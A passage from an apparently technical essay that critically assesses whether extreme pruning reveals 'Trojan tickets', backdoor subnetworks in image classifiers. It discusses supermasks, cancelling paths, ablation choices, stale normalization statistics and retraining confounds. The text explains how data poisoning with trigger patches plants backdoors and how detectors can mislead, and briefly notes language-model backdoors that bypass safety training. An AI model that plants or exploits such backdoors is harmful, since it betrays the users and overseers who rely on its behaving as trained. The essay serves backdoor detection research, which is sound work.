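None of this theory had initially controlled how sparse the subnetwork is. The subset-sum construction keeps a constant share of the random network's weights, because it uses many of them to imitate each target weight. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out what happens when the subnetwork may keep only a share γ. Other things being equal, the random network has to grow in proportion to 1/H(γ), where

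H(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1−γ) log₂(1−γ).

H is 1 when γ is one half and about 0.0062 when γ is 0.0005, the share of weights that a Trojan ticket keeps. By this formula, a random network needs about 160 times as many weights when the mask may keep only that share as when it may keep half. The sparser subnetwork ends up with about a sixth as many weights as the one that keeps half. Natale and colleagues also proved that this trade-off is close to unavoidable.

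### Many abilities from one set of weights

If the mask supplies the ability, different masks should give the same weights different abilities. In *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), Wortsman and colleagues froze one random network and learned a separate mask for each of 2,500 tasks. Each task used MNIST images with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order unique to that task. Because the weights never changed, learning a new task could not damage an old one. The researchers could often identify the right mask for an input from the network's output with a single gradient step.

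Masks can also affect how a network reacts to small changes in its input, which is closer to what a backdoor does. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu et al., 2021) is about adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. The usual defense is to train a network's weights on such images. Fu and colleagues instead left the weights at their random initial values and used the images to search for masks. The subnetworks they found resisted the alterations as well as or better than trained networks of similar size.

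### Masks on trained networks

Masks can also teach new tasks to trained networks, which matters because backdoored networks are not random. The first prominent example is older than the supermask experiments. In *Piggyback*, from 2018, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik froze image classifiers trained on ImageNet and learned a mask for each of several new tasks, including telling apart bird species, car models and painting styles. Accuracy was comparable to that of networks whose weights had all been trained further on the new task, even on sketches and paintings, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Each new task took one bit per weight to store.

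Each task also got its own trained output layer, so the results weren't due to the mask alone, but training only a new output layer worked clearly worse. A mask that created a backdoor would not need a new output layer, because the target class is already one of the network's outputs.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues did the same for language models in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. On eleven language tasks, learned masks on BERT and two related models performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

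For backdoors, these results may be more worrying than the ones on random networks. An image classifier that has never seen a trigger still has neurons that respond to edges, corners and patches of color, which are the features that make up a yellow square. A search that can build a bird classifier out of a general-purpose network could presumably also build a detector for a small colored square. If it did, every kept weight would be unchanged from the dense network, and the result would look the same as a real backdoor to whoever ran the search.

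These methods all use data from the new task to search for a mask. The learned masks are fitted directly to its examples, and the masks that Zhou and colleagues took from a training run depend on weights trained on the digits. Pruning a finished network once by magnitude, without retraining or triggered images, draws on no information about the trigger beyond the network's own weights, so it could create a response to that particular trigger only by accident.

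### How much a tiny mask can specify

A rough count shows that a mask keeping only about 140 weights is still large enough to hold a description of a trigger. The mask's small size therefore doesn't prove that the ticket's information about the trigger was already in the weights, because the search could have supplied it.

The standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has 268,336 weights in its convolutional and output layers, and some versions have slightly more. Keeping 0.05% of roughly 270,000 weights leaves a ticket with about 135.

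Picking one weight out of 270,000 takes about 18 bits of information, since log₂ 270,000 ≈ 18.04. Picking 135 of them in order takes 135 × 18.04 ≈ 2,436 bits. The order doesn't matter in a mask, which removes log₂(135!) ≈ 766 bits. The choice of mask can therefore carry up to

log₂ C(270,000, 135) ≈ 2,436 − 766 = 1,670 bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

A 5×5 color patch has 25 pixels with three color channels each, so at the usual 8 bits per channel, specifying it completely takes 25 × 3 × 8 = 600 bits. The mask could therefore encode the whole patch more than twice over. The gray patch takes only 200 bits to specify, and its ticket keeps about 80 weights, so the choice of which weights to keep can encode about 1,050 bits.

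*LotteryCodec* (2025) shows that a mask can literally store a picture. It compresses an image by searching a random network for a subnetwork that represents the image.

However, 1,670 bits is only an upper limit. Many masks produce the same function, and with 135 weights spread over twenty layers, most masks leave the kept weights disconnected from each other, so no information about the input reaches the output. There may be no mask that detects the trigger, and if there is one, the search still has to find it. Natale and colleagues use the same kind of counting to prove that their trade-off is close to unavoidable. For pruned networks to imitate every function in a family, there must be at least as many masks as distinguishable functions, but having that many masks doesn't guarantee that pruning can imitate them all.

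The 600 bits are a similar limit, since a detector doesn't need to store the whole patch. It only has to distinguish images with the trigger from images without it, and a few pixels in an unusual combination might be enough. The estimate therefore rules out one quick defense of the premise, that so few weights can't offer enough choices, but it doesn't show that a search would succeed.

### Are Trojan tickets too sparse for this?

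The best reply on behalf of Chen and colleagues is that supermasks keep far more weights than a Trojan ticket does. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) froze a random network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and compared methods of finding masks that would make it classify FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures in ten classes. One method, edge-popup, scored 77.7% when it kept 10% of the weights, but only 60.6% when it kept 5%. Their own method, which lets the search decide how many weights to keep in each layer, scored 78.0% with 10%. Random masks stayed near chance.

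Christopherson and colleagues also tested masks from iterative magnitude pruning, the family of methods that Chen and colleagues used. When they applied these masks to the starting weights, accuracy was 64.2% with 10% of the weights and 62.1% with 5%. This method doesn't try to make the untrained subnetwork accurate, but its masks still contain enough information about clothing to raise a random network's accuracy from 10% to over 60%.

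The table compares these results with the Trojan ticket. The counts for the digit and clothing networks are calculated from each network's size and the share of it that was kept.

| Network | Task | Weights kept | Share kept | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, fully connected | Handwritten digits | at least 29,000 | at least 11% | 95.3% accuracy |
| Random Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 20.6 million | 30% | 73.3% accuracy |
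| Random, fully connected | Pictures of clothing | about 16,700 | 5% | 60.6% accuracy |
| Trojan ticket (ResNet-20, retrained weights) | Responding to a colored patch | about 140 | 0.05% | 94.49% attack success rate |

Even the sparsest of these supermasks keeps 100 times the Trojan ticket's share of the weights. If the mask on the digit network kept 11% of the weights, the choice of which ones to keep could carry at least 130,000 bits, about 80 times as many as in a Trojan ticket's mask.

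The existence theorems give little help at this sparsity. A lemma in Malach and colleagues' proof lets us estimate what their construction would need for a single neuron that takes a whole color patch, or 75 values, as input. The subnetwork would need only about 300 weights, close to the size of a Trojan ticket. But to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability, the construction would have to pick those weights from a layer of more than 20 billion random neurons. This bound is very loose and gives a sufficient size, not a necessary one, so smaller networks may well work, but it doesn't show that a network of 270,000 weights contains such a detector.

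Existing algorithms may also miss very sparse subnetworks that do exist. Natale and colleagues cite work by Fischer and Burkholz, who planted sparse subnetworks inside large random ones and tested whether pruning algorithms could recover them. Their evidence suggested that sparse subnetworks typically exist for common tasks but that the algorithms have trouble finding them. The drop in edge-popup's accuracy between 10% and 5% could therefore be due to a weakness in the algorithm.

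But recognizing a fixed patch is far easier than recognizing digits, clothes or ImageNet photographs, because the patch looks the same in every image. A detector for a patch in a known position needs at most 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. In Malach and colleagues' lemma, the width needed to imitate one neuron grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs it reads, so reading 75 values instead of 3,072 reduces the required width by a factor of almost 70,000. A Trojan ticket also only has to give the target class when the patch is present, and can give any mixture of wrong answers when it isn't.

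The high sparsity of Trojan tickets is therefore evidence against the idea that the mask alone created them, though it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. The supermask experiments used harder tasks and kept many more weights, so they don't show what a search could do with 140 weights and a patch. Rough arithmetic about bits won't settle the question either, because the answer depends on how many of the possible masks give a working detector, and nobody has counted those.

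## Can deleting weights expose a backdoor that the full network does not show?

Pruning once by magnitude is unlikely to create a backdoor, but it can change how the network responds to the trigger. Some weights may raise the target class's score while others lower it, and deleting the ones that lower it leaves nothing to offset the rest. The argument that pruning locates an existing backdoor depends on the kept weights working the same way alone as they did in the dense network.

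### Three paths that cancel

Suppose an image classifier has three paths that respond to a trigger, where a path is a chain of connected weights from the image to the output. On a triggered image, one path adds 4 points to the target class's score, and each of the other two subtracts 2. On ordinary images, all three contribute nothing. The correct class normally beats the target class by 3 points (the clean margin), so the trigger has to add more than 3 points to change the answer.

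| Paths deleted | Trigger's effect on the target class's score | Answer on a triggered image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | Correct class, by 3 |
| One −2 path | 4 − 2 = +2 | Correct class, by 1 |
| Both −2 paths | +4 | Target class, by 1 |

If the −2 paths run through smaller weights, magnitude pruning deletes them first. The pruned network still classifies ordinary images correctly but outputs the target class whenever an image contains the trigger, so it has a backdoor. The dense network doesn't show this behavior, even though pruning didn't change any of the weights it kept. Deleting only one of the −2 paths has no visible effect, so the backdoor would appear suddenly as pruning continued.

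Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Until Sparse*, produced image classifiers whose attack success rate averaged below 5% before pruning and above 95% after a standard form of it. Finding a backdoor in a pruned network therefore does not prove that the dense network's behavior shows one. But the researchers designed their classifiers to behave this way, so the result is little evidence of what happens in networks trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way. Ordinary training rewards a response to the trigger, so it does not obviously encourage paths that cancel that response.

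The dense networks that Chen and colleagues pruned did respond to the trigger, but cancellation could still mislead someone studying the resulting tickets. If the example also had sixteen weak paths, each worth +0.5 on a triggered image, the trigger would add 8 points in the dense network, enough to give the target class. If heavy pruning then removed the weak paths and both −2 paths, the remaining +4 path would also give the target class. But the dense network doesn't need that path, because without it the trigger would still add 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 points. The two networks would have the same attack success rate while relying on largely different paths.

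### Suppressed or absent

In the original three-path example, one could say that the dense network has a suppressed backdoor, because its +4 path responds to the trigger exactly as it does in the pruned network. Recording the activity along that path would show the response. One could also say that the dense network has no backdoor, because its output never depends on the trigger.

The two readings rest on the same facts but define "containing a backdoor" differently. Neither supports the claim that the dense network *uses* the +4 path to respond to the trigger, because the dense network doesn't respond to it. Which reading is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone about to prune a downloaded network should worry about a suppressed backdoor, but someone studying which weights produce the network's present behavior has no backdoor response to explain.

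The term "suppressed" needs some limit, though, because even a random network contains a great many backdoors if any mask is allowed. A reasonable condition is that the path must already respond to the trigger in the dense network. The +4 path meets this condition, but the neuron in the earlier example, whose weights of +3 and −3 cancel, does not, because it stays off until pruning removes the −3 weight. In that case, it seems better to say that pruning created the detector.

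*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a *hidden pathway* as a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behavior when researchers intervene. The paper's interventions overwrite a network's internal activity instead of deleting weights. In one example, four inputs feed three neurons, and a positive total output means class A. The third neuron has weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1 and is off for every natural input. When the researchers add the average difference between the two classes to two class B inputs, both switch to class A as intended, but one switches only because the third neuron turns on.

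Deleting a weight can do the same thing to this neuron. The two class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the neuron's sum is 1 − 1 = 0 for both. Deleting the first −1 weight raises both sums to 1 and leaves the neuron off for both class B inputs, so a neuron that was off for all four inputs now turns on only for class A.

Grant and colleagues argue that a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but may be harmless if the intervention is only meant to support a claim about what the network would output after the change.

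The best evidence on how common hidden pathways are comes from language models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models, the largest with about seven billion weights, and made sure that the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then searched for changes to the models' activity that would switch an answer, for example from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways were of a kind that shows up as unusual activity in single neurons, they accounted for more than half of the effect in 81–100% of the successful changes on this task. An optimized search evidently finds hidden pathways easily if they exist.

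Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful changes in the GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons being active outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine information. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Because they changed activity, not weights, the results are only indirect evidence about pruning.

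### Why zero is not a neutral value

Deleting a weight fixes its contribution at zero. This is appropriate for finding out what the pruned network does, since that network computes with the zero, but it is a poor way to find out what the kept weights do in the dense network. Suppose a neuron receives an input that averages 10 through a weight of 0.5, then adds a constant of −5. In the dense network the sum is usually near zero, so the neuron reacts to whether the input is above or below average. Deleting the weight removes this information, but it also lowers the sum by 5 on average, which could keep the neuron off regardless of its other inputs.

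Researchers who study language models often replace a component's activity with its average over some set of reference inputs (*mean ablation*) or with its value on another input (*resample ablation*). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that both methods remove only what varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. The choice of reference inputs therefore matters a great deal for backdoors. In the three-path example, it decides whether there is a backdoor at all:

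| What replaces the two −2 paths | Trigger's effect | Does the trigger force the target class? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | +4 | Yes |
| Their mean over ordinary images (0 each) | +4 | Yes |
| Their mean over triggered images (−2 each) | 0 | No |
| Their mean over an even mix (−1 each) | +2 | No |
| Their values on one random image from the mix | 0 or +4 | Half the time |

When the reference images contain the trigger, the response to the trigger is constant, so the replacement preserves the cancellation. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor choices like these also changed the scores of published language model circuits. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the method used to test it.

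Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes information that the rest of the network needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the rest of the network treats the input like a different one, or in a way it never treated any training input. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that does the least damage:

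a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of L(Mₐ(x), M(x)).

M(x) is the full model's output, Mₐ(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

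They compared these methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing it with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as using resampled values. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore spoofing. When they kept a circuit of 1,000 connections and replaced everything else, the best circuits they found with optimal constants had 62% less error than the best with means and 88% less than the best with resampled values.

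Optimal constants can also mislead a search for backdoors. If someone fits them only to triggered images, the constants can push the output toward the target class by themselves, so even an empty circuit would seem to contain the backdoor. Fitting them to ordinary images as well would penalize constants that do this.

More recent results differ on how much the replacement value matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five language models and measured the drop in accuracy on six tasks. The drops from replacing circuits with zeros were highly correlated with the drops from replacing them with means (r = 0.97) when the circuits consisted of large components, and somewhat less so (0.80 to 0.86) when they consisted of single neurons. But the circuits made of large components contained at most a fifth of a model's components, so most of the model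 kept running normally. A Trojan ticket keeps 0.05% of the weights and zeroes the rest, which creates far more opportunity for spoofing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that how much the replacement value matters can depend on the test. The paper ranks attention heads, which are components of a language model, by how likely they are to be backups that take over when other heads are removed. A simple ranking that removes one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement values and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper's own method, which accounts for what happens once other heads are missing, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four kinds of replacement tested.

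Mean ablation can also make a circuit look better than a stricter test would. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, but reports that substituting random values from other inputs was a much harder test in early experiments.

### Normalization layers that no longer fit

Many image classifiers, including the ResNets in the Trojan ticket experiments, have another source of distortion. *Batch normalization* rescales the output of each channel, which is a group of neurons that look for the same feature across the image. In a finished network it computes

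γ·(x − μ)/σ + β,

where x is the channel's raw output, μ and σ are its average and spread as recorded during training, and γ and β are learned constants. Pruning changes x but leaves the recorded μ and σ as they were. If a channel loses all its incoming weights, x is zero for every image, but the result is β − γμ/σ. With μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the channel outputs 2 for every image. Deleting its weights has left it permanently on.

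*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) describes how this mismatch compounds across a network. Pruning makes each channel's output vary less, and dividing by the old, larger standard deviation does not restore the variation. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% remains after 25 layers, and the final layers respond almost identically to every image. When 90% of the weights in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 were deleted in one shot, the network assigned over 99.4% of images to a single class and its accuracy was 11.79%.

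If that class were the target class, this network would look like a winning Trojan ticket without detecting any trigger. Chen and colleagues retrained their networks after every round of pruning, which normally updates μ and σ, so such a collapse is less likely to explain their tickets. But retraining may not always prevent it. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), about pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, found displaced statistics even in some models pruned gradually.

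Stale statistics can also hide an ability. Saikumar and Varghese re-estimated μ and σ by running 6,400 training images through the pruned network, without changing the kept weights. The ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 11.79% to 49.16%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, had 20% of its weights left, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from under 4.1% to 78.9%. A pruned network that doesn't respond to the trigger might therefore respond again after the same repair, so it makes sense to measure attack success rate before and after it.

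Re-estimating normalization statistics to repair a pruned network also changes the function that the kept weights compute. ResNet-20 has 688 normalized channels with two statistics each. That makes 1,376 statistics, about ten times the number of weights in a winning Trojan ticket, although many of the channels would be dead in so sparse a network. According to *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026), pruning damages some channels much more than others, and nearly dead ones may have no signal left to recover. Its method therefore rescales channels individually before re-estimating the statistics.

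Researchers who train the dense network themselves can avoid stored statistics. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) learned masks for parts of a visual task, such as judging whether one shape is inside another. They replaced batch normalization in their ResNets with a version that computes new statistics from each image, because the dense network's statistics "do not apply to the subnetworks".

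## How much of the Trojan ticket came from the search?

A winning Trojan ticket may respond to the trigger because the dense network had a backdoor, but the pruning procedure could also be responsible. Retraining between cuts could have taught the ticket its response, or information about the trigger could have guided the choice of weights. The ticket might also give the target class for almost any image, with or without the trigger, and the same procedure might give similar results on networks without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues ran comparisons that bear on all these possibilities, and some of the results count against their interpretation.

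### Retraining between cuts

Removing 20% of the remaining weights at a time takes 34 cuts to get down to 0.05% of the original network. Only the first cut ranks the weights of the original dense network. Each later cut ranks weights that were retrained in a smaller network, which has only about 174 weights by the last cut. If each round used the 200-epoch schedule that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, training went through the data, including the 500 triggered images, about 6,700 times.

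The kept weights in these tickets are therefore not the dense network's own, so the dense network may have contributed very little. A network with 174 weights can't learn much, but during retraining it might learn to link the patch to the target class. That alone would give it a high attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy, just like a winning Trojan ticket.

It is unclear, though, why training would favor the trigger under the rival account. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on the usual training objective. Triggered images were 1% of the data, so learning the trigger and nothing else would lower the average loss by only about 0.023. Learning that ships and airplanes tend to have blue backgrounds would probably lower it more. The discovery account has a similar difficulty, because its ticket went through the same retraining and still performed near chance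 on the ordinary images that made up the other 99% of the data.

Chen and colleagues also tried one-shot magnitude pruning and report that it produced winning tickets too. If they pruned a trained network once and didn't retrain it, the kept weights were unchanged and retraining can't explain the result. But they don't say whether they retrained the network after pruning. They describe pruning in general, both one-shot and repeated, as training the dense network, deleting weights, and fine-tuning what is left to recover accuracy. Their published code lists scripts for the repeated procedure, the Trojan score and trigger recovery, but none for one-shot pruning.

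If they retrained the ticket, the one-shot result doesn't answer the objection. Without retraining, the ticket may simply predict the target class for every input. Saikumar and Varghese's ResNet-20 collapsed to a single class in this way after one-shot pruning, even though the share of weights it kept was 200 times a Trojan ticket's.

A third method, SNIP, also produced winning tickets, and this may be the best evidence in *Quarantine* for the retraining objection. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) describes SNIP as pruning the network before training starts. It runs some training data through the randomly initialized network and scores each weight by |g·w|, where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in one step, and the remaining sparse network is trained. A standard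 SNIP ticket therefore comes from an untrained network, so there was no backdoor to find when SNIP selected the mask. If Chen and colleagues used SNIP in this form, they showed that training on poisoned data *after* pruning is enough to produce a winning Trojan ticket.

Frankle and colleagues also tested whether it matters which weights a SNIP mask keeps. They shuffled the mask at random within each layer, preserving only the number of weights kept there, and the trained networks did as well as before or better. Giving the kept weights new random starting values did no harm either. Both changes lowered accuracy for masks made by magnitude pruning after training. So a SNIP mask seems to contribute little beyond the layer proportions, and the sparse network learns the rest. These experiments used more moderate sparsities than a Trojan ticket's, so the result may not apply exactly to Trojan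 tickets. *SNIP* (2018) reports that heavily pruned networks were worse at fitting random labels but could still learn to classify images, which fits the idea that a small network learns whatever is simple in its data.

The discovery account has better support at lighter sparsities. Jia and colleagues' one-shot pruning left the attack success rate at 100%. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), the attack success rate stayed at nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and celebrity faces, even after a pruning defense had lowered clean accuracy by about 10%. These results make it likely that an ordinary backdoor survives a good deal of pruning, but not that pruning isolates it.

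### How information about the trigger could enter

Magnitude pruning has an advantage over a learned mask because it never measures attack success rate. Yu and colleagues planted two more kinds of backdoor in their language models, one that bypassed safety training and one that caused wrong labels. They found circuits with attack success rates above 90% for both, but their search trained the circuits to achieve high attack success. A mask of 140 weights is large enough to encode a description of the trigger, but magnitude pruning has no direct way to put one there.

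Poisoned data affects the mask indirectly, because training on it makes some weights larger than others. If this happens while the dense network is training, it supports the discovery account, in which the dense network learned the trigger, the weights responsible grew, and pruning kept them. But 33 of the 34 cuts depended on later training, so the mask also reflects what the smaller networks learned.

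Random pruning failed to produce a winning ticket, and Chen and colleagues take this to support their view that an appropriate sparse pattern captures the backdoor. The failure rules out the idea that any 140 weights would work. At this sparsity, however, random masks fail for a much simpler reason, which is that they usually disconnect the input from the output. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights. If each has a 0.05% chance of staying, there is an 81% chance that none stay, and then nothing about the image reaches the rest of the network. The output layer has 640 weights, with a 73% chance that none stay. Only about 5% of random masks keep at least one weight in both layers, and many of those will have no unbroken path between them.

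*PHEW* (2020) reports a related effect in VGG-19, where deleting random connections suddenly failed at low density because of *layer collapse*. The paper proposes keeping random complete paths from input to output instead. *Input-Layer Starvation*, a recent paper on intrusion detectors, confirms how much depends on the first layer. Cutting that layer from 192 weights to 10, with the other layers held at 80% sparsity, left the detector scoring 0.016 out of 1. A network of a different design had tolerated heavy pruning elsewhere, but its performance also collapsed when it lost most of its input weights.

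A fairer control for the Trojan ticket would train networks made of random complete paths on the same poisoned data, with as many weights in each layer as the ticket has. If these networks still failed to respond to the trigger, the particular choice of weights would matter. Retraining would explain most of the ticket's response if they succeeded.

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of weights removed per round. Removing 10% or 20% produced winning tickets, but removing 40% did not. They suggest that cuts this large are too aggressive to preserve information about the trigger. The failure rules out a crude version of the retraining objection, that any network pruned this far and retrained on poisoned data will end up with a backdoor. The 40% schedule still trains the network about 15 times before only 0.05% of the weights remain, compared with 34 times for the 20% schedule.

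Another possible explanation is that the procedure skips over a narrow range of sparsity in which a winning ticket exists. Each cut removes 40% of the remaining weights, so successive tickets keep about 0.078%, 0.047% and 0.028% of the original weights. Chen and colleagues' explanation is also hard to reconcile with their one-shot result. One-shot pruning makes a single, much larger cut, so if large cuts destroyed the information, it should have failed too. Retraining after that cut would explain why it didn't.

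### A ticket that always gives the target class

The colored-patch ticket has an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%. A network that always outputs the target class would get similar results, 100% and 10%. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the ticket assigns images without the trigger to the target class, so we can't tell from these two numbers whether it reacts to the trigger.

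A network that ignored the trigger completely could produce both numbers. Suppose it assigns 94.49% of images to the target class, regardless of their true class. A tenth of the test images belong to the target class, so they contribute 9.45 percentage points of clean accuracy. The other 1.93 points must come from the 5.51% of images it assigns to other classes, so it must classify about 35% of those correctly. A nearly collapsed network that still recognizes a few easy images could plausibly do that.

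The patch attacks also push a collapsed network toward the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the 500 poisoned images come evenly from all ten classes, relabeling them leaves 5,450 images labeled as the target class and 4,950 in each of the others. A network whose output doesn't depend on the image then does best by always predicting the target class. The clean-label attack changes no labels, so it creates no such imbalance, and Chen and colleagues found winning tickets there too. Random pruning is also some evidence against this explanation. If the randomly pruned networks were trained on the poisoned data, many of them should have collapsed to always predicting the target class, yet none counted as a winning ticket.

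Choosing the ticket with the highest attack success rate makes a false positive more likely. Pruning 20% of the remaining weights at a time produces 14 tickets between 99% and 99.95% sparsity. If each ticket predicted the same class for every image, and that class were chosen independently at random from ten, the chance that at least one ticket would always predict the target class is 1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 77%. Real tickets are not independent, since each contains the next, and choosing by Trojan score doesn't use the trigger. Even so, a ticket chosen as the best of many damaged networks needs to be checked on ordinary images.

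The size of the recovered trigger is the best available evidence on whether the ticket gives the target class for every input. The search for a trigger favors small patches, so if the ticket always gave the target class, no patch would be needed and the search should return a size close to zero. For the colored patch, it returned 29.8 with noise images, 28.3 with ten photographs and 40.4 with a hundred. A patch was apparently needed, which is good evidence that the ticket is not a strictly constant network.

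But the reply doesn't exclude a network that gives the target class for *most* images. If 94 out of 100 base images already get the target class, the search still needs a patch to change the other six. The search also uses gradient descent, which can stop before the patch is as small as possible, so a smaller patch than the one it finds might also work. On Restricted ImageNet, the ticket's patch had a size of 193.1, while the true trigger covers 4,096 pixels. The ticket might be responding to a small part of the trigger, or it might already lean toward the target class and need only a small change to the input.

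The success of the recovered patches is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search can also find an effective patch in a sparse network that hardly responds to the real trigger. Chen and colleagues also ran the search on tickets with both low clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. On Restricted ImageNet, one of these gave a patch for the wrong class that scored 99.6%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 tickets of this kind gave wrong-class patches that scored 52.1%, 58.5% and 64.3% for the three types of trigger.

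Collapse toward the target class could also be a genuine sign of a backdoor. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) made small changes to the weights and biases of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, choosing the changes that would cause the most errors on ordinary images. The two backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors went to the target class even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang attribute this to neurons that stay near zero on ordinary images and respond to the trigger. Scaling up such a neuron's weights or bias can switch it on without the trigger.

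Pruning also disturbs a network, though not in a way chosen to cause errors. A backdoored network might therefore collapse toward its target class *because* it has a backdoor. The collapse would then be useful for detection, but the 140 remaining weights would not be a trigger detector. Pruning could have removed whatever normally keeps the backdoor off.

### Results from clean data

Chen and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a clean CIFAR-10 training set, then searched for a trigger for each of the ten classes. The sizes they found were:

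| Class | Dense network | Ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 254 | 436 |
| 1 | 107 | 292 |
| 2 | 123 | 476 |
| 3 | 126 | 379 |
| 4 | 233 | 300 |
| 5 | 169 | 303 |
| 6 | 187 | 301 |
| 7 | 260 | 240 |
| 8 | 265 | 392 |
| 9 | 207 | 259 |

The clean ticket's smallest patch is 240, about eight times the backdoored ticket's 29.8, and it isn't unusual among its ten patches. The standard outlier test measures each class's distance from the median in units of 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, and flags patches more than 2 units below the median. For the clean ticket, the median is 302 and the unit is 77.8, so the smallest patch, for class 7, is only 0.8 units away. In the dense network, class 1 is 1.0 unit away, so the test raises no false alarm for either network.

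This result counts against the idea that extreme pruning always creates a small trigger for some class. It says less about retraining, because the clean run differed from the backdoored runs in two respects: the dense network had learned no trigger, and the retraining data contained none. Separating the two would take four combinations:

| Dense network trained on | Pruned and retrained on poisoned data | Pruned and retrained on clean data |
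| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data | Winning Trojan tickets | Not reported |
| Clean data | Not reported | No unusually small trigger |

The bottom left combination, pruning a clean network and retraining it on poisoned data, would be the most informative. If it produced the same kind of ticket, the ticket's response would not depend on a backdoor in the dense network.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the search for winning tickets with different random seeds. They report that on clean data, the Trojan score identified "the wrong occurrence of ASR peaks" in 2 of 10 runs. With clean-label attacks, it failed to locate the winning ticket accurately in 3 of 10 runs.

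If we treat these as the alarm rates of a backdoor detector, it raises an alarm in 70% of backdoored networks and 20% of clean ones. An alarm is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely when there is a backdoor. If we initially thought a backdoor was as likely as not, an alarm would raise the probability to 3.5/4.5 ≈ 78%. If only one network in a hundred had a backdoor, an alarm would raise it to about 3.4%.

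With ten runs on each side, the ratio is very uncertain. A standard approximate 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 13, and a ratio of 1 would mean the score is useless. Clean-label attacks are among the harder cases, so the score might do better with ordinary patches.

The two kinds of error may not be comparable either. In the clean-label failures, the score peaked at the wrong ticket, but that peak might still warn a defender that something was wrong. The errors on clean data could be false alarms, or they could also be misplaced peaks. If they were misplaced peaks, some tickets from clean networks had peaks in attack success rate even though those networks had never seen the trigger. A collapsed network that happened to predict the target class for every input would produce such a peak. The ratio of 3.5 is therefore only a rough guide to how well the score detects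 backdoors, and it doesn't measure how likely it is that the ticket came from the dense network.

### Why brief fine-tuning weakens the ticket

Ten more training steps on the poisoned data lower the ticket's attack success rate. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the sparse pattern encodes most of the backdoor. That seems backward, because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not the pattern, so a backdoor held mostly in the pattern should survive. The drop suggests that the values matter a great deal, although the pattern could still be necessary without being sufficient.

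So little training also has an oddly large effect on a network that has just finished a full training schedule. The order of the steps may explain this. Chen and colleagues list the steps as train, prune and reset, with no reset after the last cut. Taken literally, this means the ticket gets no training after its final cut, which deletes about 35 of the 174 remaining weights. They also describe the weights as fine-tuned for the mask, so the order isn't certain. If the ticket does go untrained after that cut, retraining between rounds would not protect it from the stale normalization statistics that make one-shot pruned networks collapse. With so few weights left, many channels probably have only one incoming weight, and deleting it could leave the channel always active.

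Fine-tuning would quickly repair some of this damage. With the usual settings, each training step replaces a tenth of the stored statistics, so ten steps replace about 65%. This repair partly restored the accuracy of Saikumar and Varghese's collapsed ResNet-20. If the Trojan ticket was predicting the target class for nearly every input, the same repair would spread its predictions over more classes and lower its attack success rate.

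The fine-tuning data could have the same effect. Ten batches of 128 images contain about 13 triggered images and 1,267 ordinary ones, so the updates mostly reflect errors on ordinary images. If the ticket assigns too many ordinary images to the target class, the quickest way to reduce these errors is to make that class less likely for every image, including triggered ones.

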